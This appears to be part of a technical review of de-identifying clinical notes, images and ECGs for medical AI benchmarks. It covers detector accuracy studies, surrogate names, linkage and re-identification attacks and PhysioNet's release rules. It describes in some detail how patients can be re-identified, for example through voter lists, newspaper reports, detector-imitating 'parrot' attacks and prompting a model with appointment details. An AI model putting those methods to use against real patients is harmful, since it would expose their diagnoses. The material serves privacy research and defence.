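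|---|---|---|
| Rules for dates, telephone numbers and similar patterns | 25.7% | 87.1% |
| Tagger trained on clinical notes | 87.0% | 58.3% |
| Local language model | 95.6% | 87.6% |
| Tagger and language model together | 98.7% | 57.1% |

The last two rows show the usual trade-off between recall and precision. The tagger found most of the place names that the language model had missed, but it also added many false positives. On a separate half of the notes, the combination (with the rules added) missed 10 of 889 identifiers at 54% precision. An older tool built on rules and dictionaries missed 24 at 73% precision, and the difference in recall was too small to be sure of. The older tool had an advantage because its developers had built it on these notes and given it lists of local names, but this also shows that rules with good local lists remain hard to beat on the notes they were built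 for.

In one of Burkin's failed designs, the language model had to confirm its own findings one by one, and it rejected about a quarter of the true identifiers. A second check by the same model can therefore cause more identifiers to be missed.

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. The toolkit needs one 16-gigabyte graphics card and takes about 7.5 seconds per discharge summary, so a single workstation could process all the summaries in MIMIC-IV in a month. The evidence is limited because the identifiers in the test notes were surrogates rather than real patient details, and all the clinical notes came from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess.

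### Names that only insiders recognise

The most revealing recent test used real identifiers. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI …*, took 100 notes from the children's cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital in Houston. Three trained annotators marked 5,322 identifiers, of which 72% were dates and 22% names. The team then ran eight language models, two purpose-built systems (Stanford's TiDE and OpenMed PII) and two simple baselines on the same notes in May and June 2026. The prompt for the language models listed the 18 Safe Harbor categories. Eight of the twelve results give the picture:

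| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 57% | 96% |
| Patterns plus a general-purpose tagger | 77% | 34% |
| Stanford TiDE | 76% | 80% |
| OpenMed PII | 80% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 88% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98% | 70% |

The other four language models were GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and two sizes of GPT-oss. The smaller GPT-oss model cut some of its answers short and performed worse than TiDE.

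TiDE normally works with a list of each patient's known identifiers, but the team turned this feature off so that every system had the same input. This probably mattered less than it sounds, because on a second set of 49 neurology notes from the same hospital, TiDE found almost 98% of the identifiers with or without the list, the best recall of any system. Those notes contained mostly ordinary names and dates. The language models did better than TiDE on notes full of local shorthand.

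In the main run, Sonnet 4.6 missed 211 of 5,322 identifiers, a recall of 96%, which left about two per note. The misses were concentrated in certain notes. A typical note had about 53 identifiers, so if DeepSeek's misses had fallen at random, about 40% of notes would have had no identifiers left. In fact about 60% had none, and no model got above 65%. At least a third of the notes therefore still contained an identifier. These were mostly notes with many local names, and those are the ones to check by hand. Safe Harbor sets no acceptable miss rate. It requires the identifiers to be removed, so a hospital that relies on software with 96% recall is trusting that the remaining ones will do no harm.

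Of Sonnet's 211 misses, 61 were local identifiers, including 38 abbreviations of institutions, such as "TCH" for the hospital itself, and 15 names of buildings or facilities. Someone who has never worked in Houston would probably miss them too. When the researchers added four kinds of local identifier to the prompt, these misses fell from 61 to 13, but precision dropped from 88% to 81%. Adding examples of what to leave alone, such as drug doses and clock times, raised precision to 83%, with recall at 97%. The team wrote both additions after studying errors in these same 100 notes, so another hospital should expect smaller gains. None of 14 set-ups with several passes or several models beat a single pass with the full prompt, which cost about one cent per note.

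Worryingly, the study's answer key missed real identifiers. The language models had removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and the scoring counted every one as a mistake. An expert reviewed 49 of these items in context, all from the ten notes with the most disagreement. All 49 were real identifiers, including operating room codes and the names of hospital buildings. The ten notes were not a random sample, so the number of real identifiers among the other items is unknown. The team then marked the same terms wherever they occurred in the ten notes, which added 227 identifiers to the key and lowered Sonnet's recall on those notes with the original prompt from 97% to 85%.

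Every recall figure for de-identification software depends on an answer key made by human annotators. If the annotators and the software miss the same identifiers, the software looks safer than it is.

It is debatable whether "TCH" identifies anyone. Palacios and colleagues count it under the "anything else" category, and the hospital, the diagnosis and a date may well be enough to identify a child with a rare cancer. The concern is weaker for MIMIC, because it is publicly known which hospital the patients attended, but the name of a specialist clinic could still narrow down who a patient is.

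### Hiding the leftovers

The main privacy argument for surrogates is that they make any identifiers the software misses hard to spot. A reader cannot tell a missed name from the false names around it, whereas any name left in a note full of blanks must be real.

The Houston figures show how much this could help. Sonnet found 5,111 identifiers and missed 211. With blanks, all 211 identifiers left in view would be real. With surrogates, the reader would see 5,322 identifiers, of which 211 are real:

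211 ÷ 5,322 = 4%

If the software replaces the identifiers it detects with fake ones, the share of visible identifiers that are real equals one minus recall. The share is slightly lower if the software also replaces false positives. Sonnet had 679 false positives, which would bring the share down to 3.5%.

The average overstates the protection for some identifiers, however. Sonnet's recall was only about 55% for the category that includes pager numbers and internal codes, so 45% of the visible items of that kind would be real. Repetition can also expose a real identifier. If the software misses "TCH" every time, those letters recur across notes while the false hospital names around them vary. An attacker could also train a similar detector on the published notes and look at whatever it fails to mark. Surrogates also leave the medical story unchanged, and a relative might recognise it without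 any names. That risk falls under the measurement of what remains after de-identification.

Even so, surrogates are better than blanks for most benchmarks, for both quality and privacy. MIMIC-IV's underscores don't show what they replaced. Burkin wrote rules to refill them with false details, but the rules could not identify from context what 41% of the blanks had replaced. Burkin then read 100 of those blanks, and all had replaced names. A model answering questions about such a note may be unable to distinguish the surgeon from the patient's son.

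Software that replaces each identifier separately can make a patient's record contradict itself. *Consistent Relexicalization of Clinical Documents using Graph-Based Approach* (Das, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one doctor, written as "Jon Smith" and then "J Smith", becomes two people, Morgan Blake and B Cooper. The patient gets a new birth date in 1980 but still talks in 2023 about turning 50, so a test question about the patient's age would have two defensible answers. The team, at Oracle, built a system that keeps a map of all the people and dates in a patient's record and replaces them consistently. It raised the share of relationships preserved from 62% to 92.5%, and the corresponding score for dates from 46% to 92%. Those are the developers' own measurements, but the baseline figures alone are a good reason to check any dataset with surrogates for contradictions.

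Stanford has published a collection of notes, with surrogates in place of the real identifiers, that others can use to test their detectors. In *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) chose 1,381 real notes to cover a wide range of ages, ethnic groups and document types. A language model marked likely identifiers, two people reviewed each note, and a senior annotator settled disagreements, which gave 10,229 identifiers in nine categories. The team then replaced the names, numbers and places with surrogates, shifted each patient's dates by between 3 and 90 days, and changed ages above 89 to 89. The age change makes the notes somewhat less useful for testing a model on very old patients, because a patient of 97 is now recorded as 89.

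Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on SHIELD, with an average recall of 90% across the nine categories. No model found more than 66% of the place names. The Stanford team also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label about 13,000 other notes and trained a small tagger on them. A hospital can run the tagger on an ordinary workstation. It found 88% of all identifiers at 89% precision. Its average across categories was lower, at 81%, because it did worst on the rarer kinds.

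### Other hospitals and other names

A detector that finds identifiers well in one hospital's notes may do badly in another's. The Stanford tagger found 79% of hospital names in SHIELD but only 39% in an older public collection, i2b2 2014, while its recall for doctors' names fell only from 90% to 85%. When Zambare and colleagues trained models on referral letters from Alberta and tested them on MIMIC-III, the recall of Qwen-7B, a medium-sized language model, fell from 90% to 64%, while BERT's barely changed. Nobody could have predicted from the Alberta scores alone which model would fail, so a hospital has to measure recall on a sample of its own notes.

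Performance also varies between patients. Zambare and colleagues trained models on notes with American-style identifiers, then replaced those with names, addresses and telephone numbers typical of other languages. BERT's recall fell from 99% on the American set to 83% for French identifiers, 80% for Mandarin and Hindi, 77% for Spanish and 75% for Bengali. Llama-70B, which was prompted, stayed between 95% and 97% but removed more ordinary text. Results for men's and women's names mostly differed by less than five percentage points.

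An overall score can hide this. Suppose a detector finds 99% of most patients' identifiers but only 75% for a group that accounts for one identifier in twenty. Its overall recall is still 98%, even though it misses a quarter of that group's identifiers. Surrogates might not help these patients much either, because if the software draws its false names from American lists, a Bengali name that the detector missed stands out among them.

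Training on identifiers from several languages looks like an easy remedy. When the same team trained its small models this way, recall was at least 95% even for a language left out of the training. The identifiers came from a name generator with a limited stock of names for some languages, so real patients' identifiers may be harder to detect. Palacios and colleagues did not compare groups of patients because, they explain, the details that would define the groups were the ones they were removing.

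### Medical facts lost by mistake

Software with high recall usually removes too much, including some clinical information. Aghakasiri and colleagues studied text that three tools had wrongly removed from MIMIC-III discharge summaries. For 500 removals per tool, a physician and a computer scientist judged whether each one changed clinically relevant information. It did in 444 cases for Deidentify, which combines a tagger with rules, 263 for a tagger trained on clinical text, and 252 for the language model Llama 3.3. Physicians rated the harm as high in 800 of these 959 cases.

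The results were much milder on 204 letters to rheumatologists, where between 14 and 89 of the 500 sampled removals mattered and Llama did worst. Only mistaken removals were sampled, so the counts do not mean that half of each note was lost. By the team's own automated estimate, around 95% of the letters' content kept its clinical meaning.

If the software removes the name of a disease because it looks like a surname, and that name is the answer to a benchmark question, a model that reads the note correctly will get the question wrong. The software's combined score for recall and precision also fell by 5% to 25% as the texts grew longer, and test writers now want longer histories.

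Software cannot yet check for this reliably. One existing measure compares the diagnosis codes a model predicts from a note before and after de-identification. On MIMIC notes, its scores had almost no correlation with the human judgements (0.04, where 1 would be perfect). Aghakasiri and colleagues proposed a replacement in which a language model compares the two versions passage by passage. Its correlation with the human judgements was 0.40 on MIMIC and 0.78 on the letters. The new measure is useful for choosing between tools, but it cannot replace reading the test items.

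Differential privacy can be used instead of, or as well as, looking for identifiers. Software adds noise, meaning random changes, so that no one person's data has much influence on the result. Miranda, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*, tried it on 102 intensive care notes by swapping words for similar ones. The only methods that kept the leakage of identifiers below 10% had a language model remove identifiers before the noise was added. Strong noise left the notes of little use for training software to recognise drugs and disorders, while weak noise weakens the mathematical guarantee that is the method's main attraction. Notes altered this way are also poorly suited to testing AI, because the drugs in them may have been changed at random.

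### Scans, X-rays and heart traces

Hospitals store most scans in a format called DICOM, in which each file contains a picture and a header with hundreds of possible fields. The header may hold the patient's name, birth date and record number, the hospital, and the scanner's serial number. Software can easily delete or replace the standard fields, but identifiers may remain in private fields added by manufacturers or in comments typed by a technician. Deleting the whole header would remove facts that a model needs, such as the spacing between slices.

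The *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (2025), known as MIDI-B, tests tools that remove identifiers from medical images. The organisers put synthetic identifiers into real clinical images and scored each tool against an answer key, both for what it removed and for what it kept. *A DICOM Image De-identification Algorithm in the MIDI-B Challenge* (2025) reports that one entrant's tool failed 158 of about 362,000 checks, for a success rate of 99.96%. Private fields accounted for 117 of the failures. The tool failed nine of the 45,931 checks on HIPAA identifiers, including two of the 32 checks on place names. As with notes, the overall success rate is a poor guide to performance on rare categories.

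Some identifiers are in the image itself. Ultrasound machines often print the patient's name and the date in a corner of the image, and old X-ray films may carry a label. Deleting the header does not remove this text. Text-recognition software can find most of it and cover it with a box, but the box may also hide anatomy. Faint or handwritten labels are harder for the software to read.

A computer can also rebuild a patient's face from a head scan. Safe Harbor covers full-face photographs "and any comparable images", so researchers commonly run software that cuts away or blurs the face. Schwarz and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic tested how well this works in a 2021 paper in *NeuroImage*, using scans and photographs of 157 volunteers. Face recognition software matched 97% of the untouched scans to the right photograph. It still matched between 28% and 38% after the scans were processed with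 one of three popular face-removal programs. Matching was easier than it would be in a large city, because the group was small and the software had a photograph of everyone in it. Face removal can also alter automatic measurements of the brain.

A chest X-ray has no identifying part that can be removed the way a face can be removed from a head scan. Packhäuser and colleagues reported in *Scientific Reports* in 2022 that a neural network correctly classified whether two chest X-rays came from the same person about 96% of the time, even when the images were taken years apart. They used a public collection of more than 112,000 images with no names attached. To identify a patient this way, an attacker would need another X-ray of the same patient from a source that gives the name. A stranger usually wouldn't have one, but an insurer or another hospital might.

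ECGs raise the same difficulty. In 2001 Biel and colleagues showed that they could tell 20 people apart by their ECGs, and engineers have since studied the heartbeat as a way to identify people. Telling 20 people apart is far easier than finding one patient among the 800,000 ECGs in the MIMIC-IV collection. But cardiologists read the same features of the heartbeat that distinguish one person from another, so removing those features would make the ECG useless for testing a model.

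## Measuring the risk that patients can still be identified

A hospital can use a detector's recall to estimate how many identifiers are left in its notes, but not how many patients could be identified from them. Some leftover identifiers, such as a pager number, may not expose any patient. Even with every identifier removed, a note may describe an accident that was reported in the local paper, which could reveal who the patient is. To estimate how many patients are at risk, researchers carry out or simulate linkage attacks, in which they try to identify people by matching details left in the records against another source.

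### Unique without a name

The table below lists six invented patients. The last two columns show how a hospital might blur their ages and ZIP codes before release.

| Age | Sex | ZIP code | Diagnosis | Age as released | ZIP code as released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | F | 02139 | Asthma | 30–39 | 021xx |
| 37 | F | 02138 | Broken wrist | 30–39 | 021xx |
| 52 | M | 02139 | Diabetes | 50–59 | 021xx |
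| 58 | M | 02141 | Diabetes | 50–59 | 021xx |
| 71 | F | 02138 | Stroke | 70–79 | 021xx |
| 76 | F | 02139 | Heart failure | 70–79 | 021xx |

In the original table, no two patients have the same age, sex and ZIP code. A neighbour who knows that a 71-year-old woman from 02138 went into hospital can find her row and learn that she had a stroke. After these details are blurred, two rows fit her and the neighbour can't tell which is hers. The released table is 2-anonymous. A dataset is k-anonymous if every combination of the chosen details that appears in it is shared by at least k records. Someone who knows only those details then has at best a one-in-k chance of picking the right record.

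Even with this guarantee, a table can reveal a patient's diagnosis. Both men in the table have diabetes, so anyone who knows that a 52-year-old man is in it learns his diagnosis without finding his row. The guarantee also covers only the details that the hospital chose to count. Almost any sentence in a discharge summary could help someone recognise the patient, so the hospital would have to count nearly all of the details. Two summaries that matched on all of them would differ too little to provide many benchmark questions. K-anonymity is therefore useful for a table's demographic columns but gives little help with notes.

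### What an expert has to decide

Under Expert Determination, an expert must judge how likely it is that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The data pass only if that risk is "very small". The expert needs suitable statistical knowledge, but no particular degree or certificate.

According to HHS, experts usually consider three things about each detail in the data: whether it stays the same over time, whether it appears next to people's names in a source the recipient could obtain, and how well it singles people out. A birth date stays the same, for example, while a blood glucose reading changes. Year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code form a unique combination for about 0.04% of US residents, but full date of birth, sex and the whole ZIP code do so for more than half. The expert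 then recommends removing, broadening or slightly altering the risky values, measures the risk again, and repeats these steps until the risk is low enough.

To carry out a linkage attack, an attacker needs a unique record, a source that names people, and some way to match the two. A patient's blood pressure readings over a week are almost certainly unique, but hardly anyone outside the hospital has a copy with the patient's name on it. The price of the other source also affects the risk. HHS points out that voter lists were free in North Carolina and cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same health data could be riskier in North Carolina.

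The law sets no maximum risk, and HHS sets no standard value of k. A dataset that is safe to share with one university team under contract may not be safe to post on a public website, where the anticipated recipients are the general public. The weakness of this flexible standard is that outsiders can't easily check whether a hospital has met it. The hospital must show the expert's analysis to HHS on request but need not publish it.

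Some experts put an expiry date on their findings because computers improve and new sources of personal data appear. The date matters for regular releases, such as monthly reports, because once it passes, an expert must reassess the risk before the next release. It offers much less protection for a public benchmark, because people keep the copies they have already downloaded.

### Voter lists and newspaper stories

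The best-known linkage attack helped to shape the HIPAA rules. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, learned that Massachusetts planned to share medical data on state employees. The files had no names but gave each person's birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code. Sweeney (2015), in *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, recalls working out how many combinations of these details were possible:

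365 birthdays × 2 sexes × 78 years of age = 56,940

An average ZIP code had about 25,000 residents. If they were spread evenly over the possible combinations of birth date and sex, about 64% of them would have a combination that nobody else there had. Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20 and looked up William Weld, the state's governor. Six voters had his birth date, three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his ZIP code. One medical record matched these details, and it was Weld's. The list covered 54,805 registered voters, so it could not by itself rule out an unregistered man with the same details.

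In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) estimated from the 1990 census that birth date, sex and ZIP code were probably unique for 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million people. With town in place of ZIP code, the figure was 53%. Golle later repeated the ZIP code calculation with the 2000 census and got 63%. Both 87% and 63% are far too high for anyone to publish those three details together, and Safe Harbor allows only the year of birth and at most three digits of the ZIP code. These percentages measure how many people an attacker with a complete list of the population could single out, not how many patients anyone has identified.

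Sweeney's later study in Washington State tried to identify real patients. Anyone could pay $50 for the state's file of 648,384 hospital stays from 2011. Sweeney searched local newspapers from that year for reports of people going to hospital, mostly after road accidents and assaults, and found 81 people whose stays should have been in the file. A program compared their age, sex, home area, hospital, month of admission and type of injury with every record.

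It found a single exact match for 35 of the 81 people, or 43%. Another 21 matched two or more records, and 25 matched none. A journalist reached eight of the 35 by phone, and all eight confirmed that the record was theirs. Ten of the 35 records contained something more sensitive than the injury, such as drug dependency or a venereal disease. A temporary worker with no technical training took five cases that the program's exact comparison could not resolve and resolved all five with free online searches.

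The Washington file would have failed Safe Harbor because it gave the full ZIP code, the patient's age in months and the month of discharge. The state could release these details because HIPAA does not cover states that collect such data. The result is therefore weak evidence about MIMIC, whose dates have been altered, but it is good evidence that an attacker could be someone with no special skill, since the method required none and the outside information came from a newspaper. Washington responded by offering the public a reduced file and reviewing requests for the full one.

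For a long time, there was little evidence on whether patients could be identified from data that met the HIPAA standard. By Sweeney's account, a 2011 review by El Emam and colleagues found 14 published attacks and set aside 11 as mere demonstrations. Only one of the other three used data that met the standard, and it found a very low risk. Sweeney objects that this study only repeated the voter-list attack, which the HIPAA rules had been written to stop. Few people were looking for other weaknesses. Journals turned down Sweeney's early studies, and a court sealed the method used in one of them. The small number of successful attacks may therefore mean either that the data are safe or that few people have tried to identify patients from them.

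### What a model can infer from a cleaned note

The most direct recent test of de-identified notes comes from New York University. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, used 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a large hospital system. They removed the identifiers with Philter, a widely used free tool, and then trained language models to guess six facts about each patient or note:

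- sex
- home borough (one of New York City's five, or elsewhere)
- the year of the note, from 2012 to 2021
- the month of the note
- whether the patient's home area was above or below the median income
- public or private insurance

They chose these as rough stand-ins for Sweeney's birth date, sex and ZIP code.

The paper starts by arguing that who a patient is and where they live affect the identifiers in a note, such as the address, as well as the medical facts and incidental details such as hobbies. De-identification removes the identifiers, but the medical facts and incidental details still carry information about the patient's identity because that identity helped produce them. In the paper's example, the patient is pregnant and loves dressage, so a reader can infer that she is a woman and probably lives somewhere affluent, although the note gives no address.

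This is hard to dispute, but it shows only that some information remains, not how much. The team therefore measured how well a model could predict the borough from different versions of the note. They used AUC, which reflects how reliably a model ranks right answers above wrong ones. A score of 50 is equivalent to guessing, and 100 is perfect.

| What the model saw | AUC for borough |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guess) | 50.00 |
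| Diagnosis only | 58.57 |
| De-identified note | 78.35 |
| Original note | 82.78 |

De-identification lowered the model's borough score by only 4.43 points. The table doesn't support Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that most re-identification risk comes from content that hospitals consider safe to share. A patient's name and telephone number add little to a guess about the borough, but they are nearly all an attacker needs to identify the patient. Removing them can therefore protect the patient very well while barely changing the borough score. Some of the remaining score of 78.35 may also come from clinic names that Philter missed, or from differences in how staff at the system's three sites write their notes.

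The team's second experiment went on to pick out individuals. The simulated attacker guesses the six facts from a note, looks in a patient database for everyone who fits, and chooses one of them at random. This succeeds only if the right patient is in the group and the attacker then happens to pick that patient. The probability of two events both happening is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given that the one has happened, so:

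Overall risk = chance that the group contains the right patient × chance of picking that patient from the group

If any of the six guesses is wrong, the patient is not in the group and the attack fails. If all six are right and the group has n people, the chance of picking the patient is 1/n. For example, if the group contains the patient 20% of the time and has 60 members, the overall risk is 0.20 × 1/60, or about 0.33%.

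An attacker can also hedge, for example by keeping both Brooklyn and Queens as possibilities. The group is then more likely to contain the patient, but it is also larger. The team tried every possible amount of hedging on each of the six facts. With the best setting, the attack identified the right patient 0.34% of the time, or about one time in 290. An attacker who ignored the notes and always guessed the most common values succeeded 0.0091% of the time at best, or about one time in 11,000. Reading the de-identified note made the attack about 37 times as successful.

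### How far to trust the 0.34%

Jiang and colleagues calculate that the same rate would expose roughly 170 patients in a collection the size of MIMIC-IV. They base this on the roughly 51,000 intensive care patients in an earlier version. Applied to the 145,915 patients with discharge summaries, the same rate gives about 500.

Both numbers depend on the size of the database, so neither is a forecast. Doubling the number of patients to search makes the groups about twice as large and cuts the risk by about half. The paper also applies the rate to 278 million Americans in cities and estimates that more than 800,000 are exposed. This estimate could hold only if the attacker had a separate, complete patient list for each hospital system of about NYU's size. In one national list, the groups would be more than a thousand times larger.

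The attack also assumes a database that names every patient and shows when they were treated and how they were insured. Voter lists contain neither of those facts. An insurer or a thief with stolen hospital files might have them, but would then already know a good deal about the patients. The false dates in MIMIC would also hinder the attack. The models guessed the month of a note from its content better than chance, but this was the weakest of their six predictions.

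The attacker also had a large set of notes from the same hospital with the right answers attached, which an outsider would not normally have. The models beat chance with as few as 1,000 training notes, so a small leak might be enough to start with. However, the study did not test whether a model trained on one hospital's notes works on another's.

On the other hand, the attack was crude, which makes the risk look lower. The six facts allow only 5,760 combinations. In a database of 170,283 patients with one note each, an attacker who guessed all six facts correctly and then picked at random among the matching patients would identify at most 3.4% of them. The attacker also used BERT, a small model from 2018, and ignored everything unusual about the patient. A person with a search engine would start with the unusual details, as the temporary worker did in Washington. Jiang and colleagues call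 their figure a conservative lower bound, but it is conservative only in assuming an unskilled attacker, and it also assumes that the attacker already has more than a real one probably would.

The figure is also an average, so it can be low even if a few patients face a very high risk. Those patients are probably the ones with rare diseases and unusual histories, whose records make good test questions. HHS expects experts to look for the record most vulnerable to identification, which they cannot find from a single percentage.

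Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) got a much higher figure in an earlier experiment, reported in *DIRI*. They trained a model to match notes from heart failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York to the right entry in a database of several thousand people. The model still matched 9% of the notes after the best of three de-identification tools had masked everything it recognised as an identifier. Matching was easier than in the NYU study because the database was much smaller, its entries included birth dates, addresses and record numbers, and the team had deliberately selected notes rich in such details. An identifier that the tool missed could therefore identify the patient directly. The result shows that the tools of the time left some patients at risk, but it provides little evidence about the risk once every identifier has been removed.

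### Removing names more thoroughly

Most studies test only one of three things: how many identifiers a tool finds, how useful the text remains, or how well an attack works. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) measured all three on the same documents. They used 400 German discharge letters from heart patients, as well as court judgments, news and emails from the energy company Enron. They combined 13 detectors and replaced everything that at least one of them marked, except dates.

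On the letters, this method found 99.98% of the words in people's names and left one of 2,800 mentions of a person. But 9.5% of the letters still contained at least one identifier of some kind.

The attack tested whether the words around a false name could reveal who the person was. A program compared those words with the words around mentions of known people in other documents and ranked the candidates. In the table, linkage is the share of attempts in which the right person ranked first.

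| | Heart letters | Enron emails |
|---|---|---|
| Words in people's names found | 99.98% | 99.06% |
| Ordinary words left alone | 86.9% | 62.4% |
| Linkage on the original text | 2.73% | 71.98% |
| Linkage after replacement | 0% | 0.93% |
| Same, with a trained attacker | 0.71% | 3.94% |
| Pure chance | 0.48% | 0.03% |

The clearest result comes from the emails, where replacing names cut linkage from 72% to under 4%, though a trained attacker still did about 146 times better than chance. When the team replaced only names that at least two detectors had marked, the detectors found 83% of the words in people's names, and linkage without training rose from 0.93% to 5.09%. In a blog post of the same title, Maier (2026) concludes that hospitals should focus on finding more identifiers, not on cleverer replacements, and judges that "pseudonymising clinical free text has become very safe".

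The medical results are too weak to support that judgement. The attack worked only 2.73% of the time on the original letters, so its failure afterwards shows very little. The 0.71% is about one success in 138 attempts. More than half of the patients appeared in only one letter, so the program had nothing to compare, and the team had inserted the names into letters that were already de-identified. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the low figures reflect the letters more than the protection. The attack also looked for people through the wording near their names, whereas a relative would look at the medical story. The study therefore does not refute Jiang and colleagues' argument about medical details, but it gives good reason to think that missed names are the more urgent danger.

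Thorough removal of identifiers also damages the rest of the text. The 13 detectors changed about 13% of the ordinary words in the letters, which is a lot for a benchmark in which one wrong word can spoil a question. Software that extracts medicines from text scored 0.371 on the original letters and 0.346 after the team replaced everything that any of 15 detectors had marked. When a majority of the 15 had to agree, the score was 0.364, too close to the original to count as a loss. Because the software scored only 0.371 on the original letters, its scores may not reflect much of the damage.

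How well surrogates hide the remaining real names depends on whether a person or software is looking for them. In a small pilot published in 2013, Carrell and colleagues had three readers search 81 progress notes for real identifiers among the surrogates, and the readers missed about 90% of the real ones. In 2019 the same group described a "parrot attack," in which an attacker trains software on the released notes to imitate the hospital's detector and uses it to find names the detector missed. The pilot is limited evidence about human readers, and an attacker who can train such software has less need of them.

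Maier and colleagues also gave a language model ten names and asked which one had been removed from a passage. On the court judgments, it was right 34% of the time when the name had been replaced with a blank labelled as a person, and 11% when it had been replaced with a surrogate. Guessing would give 10%. They suspect that the model had memorized the public judgments in training and that the false names misled it. On the German letters, which are not public, it did no better than chance in either case. Blanks may therefore protect patients less well than surrogates if the original notes ever leak onto the web.

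The information an attacker already has can matter more than the quality of the attacker's software. In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) had a small language model restore hidden details in 127 court judgments. It restored 14.5% of them exactly when given general background documents, and 48.7% when given a collection that included the original judgments. A version of the model trained to reason restored 15.3% and 57.2%, respectively. Court judgments are not clinical notes, but the pattern fits the legal test, which depends on what the anticipated recipient could find out.

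### Models that remember their training notes

Sharing a model can also expose patients, even if nobody releases the notes. Researchers often share language models trained on clinical text, and these models may have memorised parts of it.

In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a model with nine billion parameters on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of US family doctors. The notes still contained names. The team then asked the model to write notes about particular patients, varying how much information they gave it, and checked whether those notes disclosed any of six sensitive diagnoses, including depression, HIV and abortion. As a control, they did the same for similar patients whose notes were not in the training data. The scores are average AUCs, on the same scale as the borough predictions.

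| What the attacker knows | Score | Advantage over patients not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | 52.8 | 0.0 |
| The same, plus name | 56.8 | 2.0 |
| The same, plus name and some medicines | 59.3 | 2.4 |
| Name, birth date, date of last visit, doctor, clinic | 73.9 | 22.3 |

An acquaintance who knew only public facts would have learned almost nothing. Someone with the details on an appointment reminder would have learned much more, with scores of 91 for abortion and 82 for HIV. Given those details, the model copied text from the patient's real notes in 96% of its attempts, on average from nearly three different notes. A partner, parent or billing clerk might easily have such a reminder, and a patient may want to hide an abortion from these people in particular.

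Two facts make this result less worrying. About 36% of the copied words were standard phrases that doctors paste into many notes, so a simple count of copied text exaggerates the harm. More importantly, the training notes were not de-identified. MIMIC-IV does not contain patients' names or real visit dates, so using them in a prompt would not help someone get a patient's information from a model trained on it. Ronaghi and colleagues also mention an earlier attempt to recover names and conditions from a BERT model trained on MIMIC-III, in which simple methods recovered nothing meaningful. That model was far smaller than the one they tested, and they have not yet repeated their own test on de-identified notes.

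De-identification does not stop a more limited attack called membership inference, in which someone works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *De-identification Is Not Enough* (Sarkar et al., 2024) showed that the attack works against models trained on de-identified clinical notes. The attacker usually needs a copy of the record already, so learning that it was in a general hospital collection reveals little more about the patient. But if every patient in the collection has HIV, membership reveals the diagnosis.

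The same study tested synthetic notes, which a language model writes to imitate real ones. Synthetic notes that were about as useful for training as real notes raised similar privacy concerns. A benchmark author who replaces real notes with synthetic ones therefore still has to measure the risk to the patients whose records the model imitated.

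## Review before release and the terms of the licence

After a team judges the remaining risk acceptable, other people must still agree that the dataset may leave the hospital. Privacy staff check how the team removed the identifiers. Lawyers check whether consent forms, research contracts or suppliers' terms limit which parts of the files the hospital may release. In Stanford HAI's *Advancing Responsible Healthcare AI with Longitudinal EHR Datasets* (2025), the team behind Stanford's release of three collections of patient records thanked governance, privacy and licensing staff, the technology department, the medical imaging centre and the libraries.

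The dataset then needs a publisher, which has to decide how much to check for itself and how much to take on trust.

### What PhysioNet checks

PhysioNet asks every submitter for a short statement on the benefits and risks of sharing the data. A team that collected new data from people must also attach its ethics board's approval or exemption, which only the editors see. PhysioNet recommends, but does not require, that authors confirm the approval covers sharing as well as collection. This is a weak point, because a board that approved a study of sepsis may never have considered putting the records online.

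Authors who work entirely from an existing dataset describe the source's ethics approval instead of attaching approval documents of their own, so no ethics board has to see the new test questions. PhysioNet supplies model wording for this description to anyone using MIMIC-IV.

Submitters also sign an upload agreement confirming that they have the right to share the files and that the files do not identify anyone. One or more specialists then review the project and give a first decision within six weeks. If they ask for changes, authors have three months for minor revisions or six for major ones. The editors can require stricter access than the authors chose.

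Much of the review concerns documentation. Authors must explain how they selected patients, who annotated the data, how they settled disagreements, how they removed identifiers, and which language models they used. Readers need these details to interpret a benchmark score, for instance to check whether the model being tested also wrote the questions. PhysioNet also recommends Croissant, a standard format that lets software read a dataset's description.

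PhysioNet's identifier rules resemble HIPAA's Safe Harbor standard, including its limits on dates and ages. Authors must remove all protected health information, but PhysioNet only recommends that they check free text and file metadata, where software most often misses it.

In November 2026, PhysioNet released a program that authors can run on their files before submitting them (*Latest News*, 2026). It looks for missing documentation, badly named files and possible identifiers. According to its GitHub page (MIT-LCP, *PhysioNet*), the program searches for patterns typical of PHI and checks only a sample of the data unless the author turns sampling off. In Burkin's test, pattern matching alone found about a quarter of the identifiers in nursing notes. A report of no identifiers from such a program is therefore weak evidence that the notes contain none.

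Nobody can change a project after publication. To correct even one answer, authors must submit a new version, number it and list the major changes. If whoever reports a score also gives the version, readers can tell exactly which test items were used.

### What users promise

Two documents govern the use of MIMIC-IV and its notes. PhysioNet's Credentialed Health Data License 1.5.0 sets out nine terms between MIT's laboratory and the user. The matching data use agreement consists of ten promises written in the first person, and its requirements are nearly the same. The table combines the two.

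| The user's promise | What it should prevent | How a breach could come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Not to try to identify any person or institution | Linkage attacks, and naming hospitals that a dataset keeps anonymous | The user publishes the result or tells someone |
| To take care not to reveal identities in publications | A case description that gives a patient away | A reader recognises the patient |
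| Not to share access with anyone | Copies reaching people who never signed | The files appear on a public site |
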